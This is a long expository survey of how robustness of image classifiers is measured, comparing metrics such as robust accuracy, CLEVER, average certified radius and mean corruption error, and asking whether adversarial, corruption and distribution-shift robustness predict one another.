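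In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered photographs side by side. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and found the altered one 60.8% of the time at 8/255. This tests whether people notice a change, but a classifier's budget should depend on whether they can still recognise the object. People can easily recognise a dog in an obviously altered picture.

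*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested whether people could still recognise objects in images covered with geometric masks. Six people labelled the images and were right more than 93% of the time at every difficulty level. This is good evidence that the masks left the objects recognisable, but the labellers had only ten very different classes to choose from. People might do worse if they had to tell apart ImageNet's many dog breeds.

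### Attacks limited to valid images

An attack can also restrict its search to changes that should preserve the object. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) uses an image editor that follows text instructions to make plausible changes to a photograph. A model that handles both images and text then checks whether the main object is still there. Such a test can cover changes that matter in practice but are too large for any pixel budget.

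The test is then only as good as the editor and the checker. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that one rival generator changed the picture's meaning and another left artefacts at the edges. A checker that misses such faults lets invalid images into the test, while one that is too strict discards real classifier failures. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, GPT-4 gave the original label for 44% of the attacked images, compared with about 64% for the average person. Used as the only checker, it would have rejected many images that people could still recognise. Newer models may well do better, but testers need human labels on a sample of the attacked images to find out.

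## Which number should summarise a model's robustness?

Even when an attack is strong and every altered image still fits its label, the tester must reduce the results for thousands of images to a number that readers can compare. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Robust accuracy at one budget

Robust accuracy depends on the budget, so the choice of budget can decide which model wins. Take two models, A and B:

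| L-infinity budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 90% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 55% |
| 8/255 | 20% | 40% |

Model A is more accurate at 4/255, and model B is more accurate at 8/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the measured budgets, B overtakes A at 4.8/255, where both score 52%.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks on 16 real models and also found that the ranking of the defences could change with the budget and the number of attack steps. They recommend a *robustness curve*, which plots accuracy against the budget. For each image, the tester searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Accuracy at a given budget is then the share of images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and on which the attack needs a larger budget to succeed.

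Averaging the curve again hides the perturbation sizes at which each model fails. With straight lines between the measured points, A and B both average 57.5% from 0 to 8/255. Averaging only the three measured values gives 56.7% for A and 58.3% for B.

Many papers report the *attack success rate* instead. For attacks that accept any wrong label, Dong and colleagues define this as the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. At 4/255, the attack succeeds on 30 of A's 90 correct images (33%) and on 25 of B's 80 (31%). B looks slightly more robust by this measure, even though A classifies more attacked images correctly at this budget. The success rate leaves out images the model got wrong before the attack, so it favours models with low clean accuracy.

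If the threat model specifies a perturbation budget, robust accuracy at that budget is the right figure to report, alongside clean accuracy. Otherwise, readers need a curve showing how robust accuracy changes with the budget.

### Minimum distortion and CLEVER

Another way to avoid choosing a budget is to measure how far each image is from the nearest change of label. This distance is the image's *minimum distortion*:

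Δ(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

Researchers usually report the average distance over the test images. If misclassified images count as zero, this average equals the whole area under the robustness curve, and a few very stable images can dominate it. For example, a model with a distance of 0.1 on each of ten images averages 0.10, while a model with a distance of 1.1 on one image and zero on the other nine averages 0.11. Many papers leave out misclassified images, but then a model's average can rise when it misclassifies borderline images.

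Attacks only give an upper bound on this distance. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates a lower bound without running an attack. It uses the same rule as Lipschitz certificates:

CLEVER = min( margin / L, R ).

L is the largest gradient of the margin within a distance R of the image. A certificate needs a proven upper bound on L, whereas CLEVER estimates L by sampling.

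1. Draw 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to them. This is one of the three shapes that the maxima of large samples can approach, and it has a finite upper end.
4. Use that upper end as L.

An image's score is the lowest result over all the wrong classes. The method works on ImageNet networks that were too large for exact verification.

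Weng and colleagues checked whether the score stays below the size of the changes that attacks find. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the L2 score was larger than the change found by Carlini and Wagner's attack for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class. On two other networks, this happened for at most 4% of the images. A true lower bound cannot be larger than a successful change, so all these scores are wrong. Others may be wrong too, because the attack may have missed a smaller change.

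Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample in which each pixel value is rounded to one of 255 levels before it reaches a vulnerable network. The network works almost as before and is just as easy to fool. But a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER therefore gives the network the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

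CLEVER's theory assumes a function without jumps. Replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies this assumption, but random points will still almost always miss the ramps. Goodfellow's more practical worry is that CLEVER gives no warning when it fails, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that the score is for designers who know their own network and can use BPDA to get a usable gradient despite the rounding. On an ImageNet network, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without any input transformation, 0.102 with coarser pixel values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the transformations did not inflate the score. This answers the counterexample for steps the designer knows about, but not for masking that nobody has noticed, and the score is still an estimate.

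### Probabilistic robustness

Minimum distortion depends on the single most harmful direction. *Probabilistic robustness* is the share of random changes that leave the answer the same:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = f(x) ), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) gives this definition alongside the worst-case one. Zhang et al. (2022), in *PRoA*, treat the worst-case definition as the special case in which the tolerated share of failures is 0%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls worst-case training overly conservative and proposes requiring robustness to most changes rather than all.

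Suppose one in a million allowed changes to an image alters the label a model gives it. The model fails a worst-case test on that image, but its probabilistic robustness there is 99.9999%. If the changes come from sensor noise, the probability is the more useful figure, although the user also has to know how often the system runs. At 30 pictures a second, the system would fail about once every nine hours if the noise is independent between pictures. If an attacker chooses the change, the probability is almost useless as a measure of safety.

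Ordinary sampling is a poor way to estimate such small probabilities. Webb, Rainforth and Teh (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted *multi-level splitting*, a method that divides a rare event into stages. The program first finds random changes that lower the margin a little. It then generates new changes from these, records how many lower the margin further, and repeats the process until some alter the label. If one change in ten passes each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but the program never has to estimate a probability below one in ten at any stage. Finding a failure proves that the model is not robust in the worst-case sense, while finding none provides only a statistical estimate.

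The result also depends on the distribution of changes. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) proposed using pairs of similar inputs that are likely to occur in the real world, but testers rarely know how likely each pair is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this by learning a deliberately pessimistic distribution. Without limits on its shape, that distribution would put all its weight on harmful changes and reproduce the worst case, so the choice of limits affects the score.

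An average robustness score can hide images on which the model always fails. A score of 99% may mean that the model fails on each image under 1% of changes, or that it fails on one image in a hundred under every change. For a medical classifier, the second case could mean that the same patients get an unreliable diagnosis every time.

### Mean corruption error

For common corruptions, the usual summary is an average over types of corruption and levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich also divided by the errors of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. For one type of corruption c,

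CE(c) = sum of the model's error rates over the five severities / sum of AlexNet's error rates over the same severities.

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Lower is better, and 100% means as many errors as AlexNet.

Dividing by the baseline's error rates stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it can also change the ranking. Suppose the baseline has an error rate of 80% on noise and 40% on brightness changes. One model has error rates of 60% and 30%, and another has 68% and 24%. The first has the lower plain average, 45% against 46%. After the division, the second has the lower average, 72.5% against 75%, because each percentage point on brightness now counts twice as much as one on noise.

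*Relative* mCE measures how much worse a model gets. It subtracts the clean error from the corrupted error, for both the model and the baseline, before dividing. Leaving out the baseline, consider these two models:

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24% | 60% | 36 points |
| Model B | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

A makes fewer mistakes on both kinds of image, but B loses less and gets the better relative score. If B's developers improved it until it matched A, its relative score would get worse. Relative mCE can help researchers study what corruption does to a model, but a buyer choosing between A and B should choose A. (Effective robustness, which a later section covers, instead compares a model's accuracy on shifted images with what its clean accuracy would predict.)

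Papers also use the same name for different quantities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) leaves out the baseline and calls the plain average error mCE, so its figures are not comparable with those from the original formula.

### Average certified radius

Research on randomized smoothing has relied heavily on the *average certified radius* (ACR). This is the average of the certified radii over all T test images, with zero for every image the smoothed classifier g gets wrong or refuses to classify:

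ACR = (1/T) · Σ R(x) · [1 if g(x) = y, otherwise 0].

Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using it.

Their theorem concerns a classifier that gives every image the same label. Noise never changes its answer, so it always gets the largest radius that sampling allows, σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set. A classifier that always answers with that class therefore has

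ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit. For any target M, a tester can therefore choose an N at which this useless classifier has an ACR above M. It is enough for N to exceed log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The printed proof has this fraction upside down, but the theorem still holds.)

The constant classifier's ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of noisy copies, N. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and the usual settings of N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, its ACR is only 0.38. To match the best CIFAR-10 result in the paper, 0.844, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ noisy copies of every image. The theorem alone is therefore of little practical concern on CIFAR-10.

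With two classes, the problem appears at much smaller N. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always gives the same label, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, and its base classifier gives the right label on 90% of noisy copies.

| Noisy copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, right on every image |
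|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking by ACR changes twice as N increases, although the classifiers stay the same. Above N = 200, the constant classifier always has the higher ACR. At N = 100,000 its ACR is about 1.9, while the other classifier's stays below 1.28, the radius for a p_A of exactly 0.9.

The smoothing formula rises very steeply as p_A approaches 1, so a small gain in p_A can add far more to the ACR on an easy image than on a hard one, in the extreme case more than 1,000 times as much. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another image adds the same 0.7. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.49 adds nothing, because the radius is zero below 0.5.

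Training methods with a high ACR show the same pattern. The simplest method, Gaussian training, trains the base classifier on noisy images. The table compares it on CIFAR-10, at σ = 1, with CAT-RS, which had the highest ACR of the earlier methods, and with a method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit ACR.

| Method | ACR | Certified at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
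| Gaussian training | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The last method has a 58% higher ACR than Gaussian training, but its accuracy is 9.5 percentage points lower. A user who cares about small changes would do better with Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that could have a high ACR while never learning to recognise some difficult faces.

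They also measured how strongly easy and hard images influence training, using the size of the gradients that update the network's weights. At σ = 0.5, easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS.

Their own method changes Gaussian training in three ways. It drops images whose p_A is still low partway through training, shows the network images with large radii more often, and searches for noise that can still make the network misclassify easy images. At σ = 1 it dropped 42% of the training images. It had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels tested, and on ImageNet its gain over Gaussian training was 85% to 97% of that achieved by the best earlier methods.

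The CIFAR-10 lead is clear only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, the reported 0.564 beats CAT-RS's 0.562, but the average of three training runs was 0.561. The argument holds even without a new record, because a method that openly ignores hard images does about as well on this metric as methods that took years of more careful work.

A model's ACR can rise without its accuracy on hard images falling. When Sun and colleagues changed only one thing at σ = 0.25, dropping low-p_A images, accuracy at radius 0 stayed almost the same (81.2% compared with 81.3%), and certified accuracy rose at every larger radius they tested. They accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. The ACR does not show whether a gain at large radii came with a loss at small ones.

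Researchers have used ACR to decide which methods are best. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten customised the base model and claimed state-of-the-art results. Seven of those based the claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

As a replacement, Sun and colleagues recommend certified accuracy at several radii, using the best noise level for each radius, if everyone uses the same N and α. Otherwise, they recommend publishing the whole distribution of p_A, estimated from many noisy copies, such as 100,000. Readers can then work out the certified accuracy for their own settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, α = 0.01 and 100 copies requires a p_A of at least 0.81. For the method in the last row of the table, 31.6% of test images reach that value,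 so that is its expected certified accuracy.

Under this proposal, one model beats another only if a larger share of its images has p_A above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. Often neither model meets this condition. In the two-class example, the constant classifier has half of its images above every threshold, while the other classifier has all of its images above any threshold below 0.9 and none above any higher threshold. The distribution shows this difference but does not rank the two classifiers. Comparisons are also fair only between models with the same σ, because doubling σ doubles the radius for the same p_A.

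### Choosing metrics by principle

To make the choice of metrics more systematic, Guo and colleagues collected 23 in a framework that covers accuracy, confidence, corruption, distance to the decision boundary and the behaviour of individual units in the network. Some of these metrics describe the test images rather than the model. The framework's main message is that a model can do well on one metric and badly on another, so testers should choose the metrics that suit their purpose.

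Two of its distance metrics show why that choice matters. One is the shortest distance, among several random directions, that an image can move before its label changes. The other is the number of steps an iterative attack needs. On ImageNet, an ordinary network scored 35.2 on the random-direction metric, and a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, scored 26.1. But the attack needed only 2.2 steps against the ordinary network and 19.9 against the TRADES one. Guo and colleagues recommend the random-direction metric for robustness to random noise, which fits these results. But a reader who knew only its name, "empirical boundary distance", might well use it to assess robustness to attacks.

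A list of 23 metrics does not settle what to do when they disagree, and it gives developers more chances to find one that favours their model. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, instead start with the mathematical properties that a good metric should have. They study models that turn each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that other programs can use for tasks such as classification. Their metrics measure how far the embeddings of altered copies of an image spread out, from 0 (most robust) to 1 (least robust). They require five properties:

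- The score always lies between 0 and 1.
- Allowing more alterations never makes the model look more robust.
- If all altered copies have the same embedding as the original, the score is 0.
- If the embeddings are spread so evenly that they cancel out, the score is 1.
- Rotating all the embeddings together does not change the score.

One of their metrics uses the largest angle between any two embeddings, and another uses the largest straight-line distance. Both fail the fourth property. For three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle, which cancel out, the angle metric gives 0.75 and the distance metric gives 0.87 instead of 1. A third metric, the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings, gives 1 in this case and satisfies all five properties.

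In practice this made little difference. The distance metric is always the square root of the angle metric, so both rank results for single images in the same order. Liu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine types of alteration. The extreme case that separates the metrics never occurred, and their findings were the same whether they used angles or the ball.

Which properties a metric should have also depends on what the user wants to know. Mean corruption error violates the second property, because adding a mild corruption to the test lowers the average error. This would be a fault in a worst-case metric but is reasonable in an average. None of the five properties requires the model's predictions to be correct.

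### Does agreement with older metrics validate a new one?

New metrics often come with evidence that they agree with established ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, offer a typical example. Their metrics use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's softmax scores p change as the image x changes:

F(x) = average of ∇log p(y|x) · ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ over the classes y, weighted by p(y|x).

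The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, written ‖F(x)‖, measures the change in the most sensitive direction. Zhang and colleagues summarise it in two ways. R_norm is the average of ‖F(x)‖ over the test images, so lower is better. R_spec is the average of 1/‖F(x)‖, so higher is better. They compared four CIFAR-10 models:

| Model | R_norm | R_spec | Success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
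| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.55% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 22.97% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.39% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.29% |

R_norm ranks the models in the same order as two older measures, a Lipschitz constant and CLEVER, and R_spec ranks them in the same order as the attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their metrics can to some extent replace CLEVER and the attack.

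But ViT-B-16 is more robust than ResNet18 by R_norm and less robust by R_spec, although both metrics summarise the same eigenvalues. R_spec averages the eigenvalues' reciprocals, which gives enormous weight to images with tiny eigenvalues, much as the ACR does to easy images. Suppose one model has eigenvalues of 1 and 1 on two images, and another has 0.01 and 2.5. The first model is better on R_norm, with 1 against about 1.26, but the second is far better on R_spec, with 50.2 against 1.

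The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Lipschitz constant, the paper's version of CLEVER and R_norm all measure how steeply the model's output changes, so they are likely to agree whether or not they predict successful attacks. The paper's version of CLEVER is only the size of a gradient, whereas the original score divides a margin by that size. PGD gave a third order, which Zhang and colleagues set aside because they had used a different attack in training. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and the older measures produced three of these rankings, so a random ranking would match at least one older measure one time in eight.

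Such comparisons can miss the effect of rescaling a model's logits. Suppose a two-class model's logits differ by 2 on some image, and all its logits are then multiplied by 10. Every label and every distance to the decision boundary stays the same, so an attacker needs exactly the same change as before. But the softmax scores move much closer to 0 and 1, and ‖F(x)‖ falls by a factor of about 500,000, so by this measure the model appears far more robust. The original CLEVER score would not change, because the margin and its gradient both grow tenfold.

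Agreement between metrics has some value, because a metric that reliably reproduces the results of a slower one can save computation. But it also reproduces the slower metric's mistakes, and where the two disagree, the comparison cannot show which is right. It is better to test whether the score predicts something users care about. Liu and colleagues did this with their embedding metrics and found that classification accuracy on altered images was roughly a linear function of the score. For distance estimates such as CLEVER, testers can compare the estimates with exact answers from complete verification on small networks.

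An even cheaper test is to score a classifier that ignores its input. This table shows the results for one that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat", with identical logits and embeddings for every image:

| Metric | Score | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, any budget | 10% | Very poor |
| Average error on corrupted images | 90% | Very poor |
| Increase in error under corruption | 0 points | Perfect |
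| Minimum distortion, correctly classified images only | Infinite | Perfect |
| Probabilistic robustness | 100% | Perfect |
| ACR, σ = 1, N = 100,000 | 0.38 | Poor, but improves with N |
| Spread of embeddings | 0 | Perfect |
| R_norm | 0 | Perfect |

The useless classifier scores badly on robust accuracy and average corrupted error because both count right and wrong answers on the altered images. Robust accuracy is therefore the safer headline figure for attacks, and average corrupted error for ordinary corruptions, as long as the report also gives the clean accuracy and justifies the budget or the choice of corruptions. The other metrics can help explain why one model does better than another, but a good score on them means little unless the reader also knows how often the model is right.

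## Does one kind of robustness predict another?

A tester who reports robust accuracy for attacks and average error for corruptions gives buyers two numbers, and most would prefer one. Combining them does little harm if the models that resist attacks also classify foggy and unfamiliar pictures most accurately, but otherwise a good overall score can hide a serious weakness.

### Accuracy against robustness

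Early evidence suggested that robustness even conflicted with clean accuracy. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks and measured how large a change it took to make each one output a randomly chosen wrong label. For L-infinity changes, they fitted the formula

size of change = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(clean error).

AlexNet has a clean error of 43.1% and scores 0.038, while the much newer NASNet has a clean error of 17.3% and scores 0.011. NASNet, though more accurate, appears to be more than three times as easy to fool.

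However, the formula describes only the six of the 18 networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. This selection guaranteed that robustness would fall as accuracy rose, because any network that was both less accurate and less robust than another was left out. One small network outside the group, MobileNet-0.50-160, had a clean accuracy of only 59.1% and was still among the easiest to fool.

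A much larger study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), compared 326 ImageNet models and found the opposite trend, with more accurate models tending to be more robust to attacks. But adversarial training still reduced average clean accuracy, from 82% to 74% in 11 comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained models. A developer deciding whether to train a network against attacks therefore faces a trade-off, but accurate models are not always fragile.

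### Correlations across 326 models

Hesse and colleagues scored each model on nine qualities: clean accuracy, three kinds of robustness, calibration (how well confidence matches the share of correct answers), balance between classes, reliance on the object rather than the background, reliance on shape rather than texture, and number of parameters.

Each robustness score is the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% accuracy on corrupted images scores 0.75. For attacks, the study combines accuracy under a single-step attack and ten-step PGD, both with a budget of 8/255. For corruptions it uses ImageNet-C, and for out-of-distribution images it uses ImageNet-R and collections of sketches, restyled photographs, edge drawings and silhouettes.

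Classifiers with higher accuracy tended to be more robust to out-of-distribution data, which is consistent with the link *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data. But adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with corruption robustness (p = 0.84) or out-of-distribution robustness (p = 0.15). If adversarial and corruption robustness were unrelated, a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would appear 84% of the time.

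The overall result combines opposite patterns in two types of model. Higher adversarial robustness went with worse performance on corruptions and out-of-distribution images among convolutional networks (CNNs), but with better performance among transformers. The negative relationship disappeared for CNNs trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of the ImageNet dataset.

An earlier study had reported positive correlations. Hesse and colleagues repeated the analysis on a similar, smaller set of models and found correlations of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with out-of-distribution robustness. A correlation found in one collection of models may therefore not hold in another, and a buyer cannot use it to fill in a missing test result.

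### What training changes

The study also compared matched groups of 11 to 25 models that differed mainly in their training. Each cell gives the average without and with the training change.

| Change in training | Clean accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More data, CNNs | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| More data, transformers | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
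| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 |
| Labelled and unlabelled images together | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.59 |
| A1, a 600-epoch training recipe | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.31 |
| Vision-language training | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

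Only self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from unlabeled images, raised all four averages, but its gain on corruptions was not statistically significant. Adversarial training raised out-of-distribution robustness from 0.60 to 0.63, which was not a significant gain either, although the paper lists this improvement among the method's benefits.

Vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, did as well on the unusual pictures as on ordinary photographs. Their training data probably included many pictures like the unusual ones, but Hesse and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because these models also beat others with similarly large training sets.

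### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

Hesse and colleagues deliberately chose fairly weak attacks for the attack scores in the table. AutoAttack, the standard set of four stronger attacks, pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 0.1 accuracy, leaving little difference between them. The researchers also cite criticism that the changes AutoAttack makes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

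They repeated the analysis with AutoAttack and report that nearly all their conclusions stayed the same. The exceptions concerned self-supervised pre-training and training on labelled and unlabelled images together. Both seemed to improve adversarial robustness under the weaker attacks, but under AutoAttack the averages stayed at 0.07 and 0.04.

The A1 recipe looks like a third disagreement. The score rises from 0.12 to 0.47 under the weaker attacks but only from 0.03 to 0.05 under AutoAttack. Hesse and colleagues count this as agreement because both scores improve, and they suggest that A1 training moves decision boundaries further from the images. If so, the score under AutoAttack should have risen a lot too. More likely, gradient masking makes the weaker attacks fail.

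This also casts doubt on the negative correlation among CNNs. The A1 models include many CNNs trained on the smaller ImageNet, and they score high under weak attacks but very low on corruptions. They may account for part of the correlation.

Hesse and colleagues are right that a test cannot rank models if nearly all of them fail it. But they weakened the attack, so their score partly measures how badly the attack works on each model. A strong attack with smaller budgets would have been a better way to separate the models.

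### Does adversarial training help with ordinary damage?

If no change of a given size can alter the classifier's label, random noise of that size cannot alter it either. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes that raising robustness to the worst-case L2 change provably raises robustness to random noise. This argument does not extend to large changes in pixel values. Lowering the contrast by a fifth moves a pixel that is 0.5 away from the average brightness by 0.1, well beyond the usual perturbation budget.

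Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested this on five broad ImageNet classes, such as "bird" and "dog". They trained the same small network in several ways and again measured the share of clean accuracy each version kept.

| Training | Noise | Blur | Contrast | Brightness | Average of ten corruptions | White-box PGD |
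|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| On PGD attacks | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| On all ten corruptions | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks are independent. Training on corruptions gave almost no protection against attacks. Adversarial training, however, clearly affected robustness to corruptions. It helped with noise and blur but made contrast and brightness changes more harmful, and these effects cancelled out in the average. Adversarial training might therefore help a developer worried about grainy night-time pictures but hurt one worried about glare.

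The evidence on natural shifts is also mixed. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which adversarial training made models less robust to distribution shift. It also analyzes training data in which a misleading cue goes with the label in, for example, 95% of images, and finds that adversarial perturbations can improve robustness to a shift, depending on the data.

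Adversarial robustness carries over much more reliably to new images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 706 models in *OODRobustBench* and found an almost perfect linear relationship between robustness to attacks on ordinary test images and on shifted ones. A model that resists attacks better than others on the usual test set will probably also do so on shifted images. However, Li and colleagues predict from this relationship that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness on shifted images.

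### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

Corruption robustness isn't a single property either. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 artificial corruptions into six categories, according to which ones a network learns to handle together. They measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both were in the same category and 0.10 when they were in different ones. A model's result on blur is therefore a poor guide to how it handles changes in colour.

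They also compared the accuracy lost on ImageNet-C with that lost on five collections of real or hand-made pictures. The correlation was 0.86 for ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs gathered in much the same way as the original ImageNet. It was 0.81 for ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, but only 0.57 for the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R.

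The correlation averaged 0.70 over the five collections, so ImageNet-C results account for about half of the variation between models. Choosing three corruptions from each of the six categories raised the average to 0.75. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) likewise found that some artificial changes predict natural shifts better than others, but none correlates highly with every natural shift.

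Laugros and colleagues call these collections "natural corruptions", although the pictures were not spoiled by a faulty lens or bad weather. For real blur, they cite earlier work in which robustness to artificial blur was a very good predictor of robustness. Artificial blur is therefore a sensible test for a classifier whose camera may go out of focus, but it is much weaker evidence of how the classifier will handle unfamiliar scenes.

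### Robustness to many attacks

Even resistance to attacks depends heavily on the type of attack. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included Lp attacks, colour changes, small shifts in pixel positions, elastic distortions and attacks on JPEG compression.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the benchmark compares each model with a specialist, a small network trained against that one attack:

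score = 100 × (model's accuracy / specialist's accuracy).

The score is the model's accuracy on attacked images as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model that gets 40% right when the specialist gets 60% scores 67. The best average over all 180 attacks was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which counts only the attack on which a model does worst compared with the specialist, was 3.30. Since the specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the model with that score classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under that attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

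The two scores also rank the models differently. The model with the best average score was trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, while the one with the best worst-case score was trained on attacks with an LPIPS budget. The three models with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth to sixth by average score and had the lowest clean accuracies of the 16.

Raising the average score did not reliably raise the worst-case score. In a separate experiment, longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, because the networks got worse at handling elastic distortions. Extra training images raised the average but left the worst-case score about the same. Larger networks, which often help against a single Lp attack, generally scored lower than smaller ones.

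The worst-case score also depends on the list of attacks, since adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it. But this benchmark's unusual attacks don't fully explain the gap. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models, and lists worst-case robustness as an unsolved problem.

### A profile instead of one score

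The different kinds of robustness are too loosely related for one test to replace the others, so an evaluation needs a separate score for each. Anyone who combines these scores has to decide how much of one kind of robustness is worth giving up for another.

Hesse and colleagues make this decision explicit in their QUBA score, a weighted average of how many standard deviations a model is above or below average on each quality. By default, each of the three kinds of robustness has a weight of 1/3, and the number of parameters has a weight of 1. Being one standard deviation smaller than average therefore makes up for being three standard deviations less robust to attacks. These weights may suit a phone app that sorts holiday pictures, but they would be a strange choice for a filter that people try to evade.

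Because users have different needs, Hesse and colleagues let them change the weights. When they doubled the weight of one group of qualities at a time, the top five models usually stayed much the same. Changing the attack had a far larger effect. Under AutoAttack, most models score so close to zero that the standard deviation shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03. An adversarially trained network that scores 0.72 is therefore about 23 standard deviations above the average of 0.04. That score contributes roughly 1.3 of the network's 1.45 QUBA points, although it has only one eighteenth of the total weight. All of the top five models under AutoAttack were adversarially trained, and none had been in the original top five.

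Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scale but creates others. It treats a gap of one point between neighbours the same as a gap of 30, and the result can depend on models that nobody intends to buy. Consider these three:

| | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 65% |
| Model B | 45% | 70% |
| Model C | 47% | 60% |

Without C, A and B tie, since each comes first once and second once. Adding C pushes B to third place under attack, so A wins with an average rank of 1.5 to B's 2, even though neither A nor B has changed.

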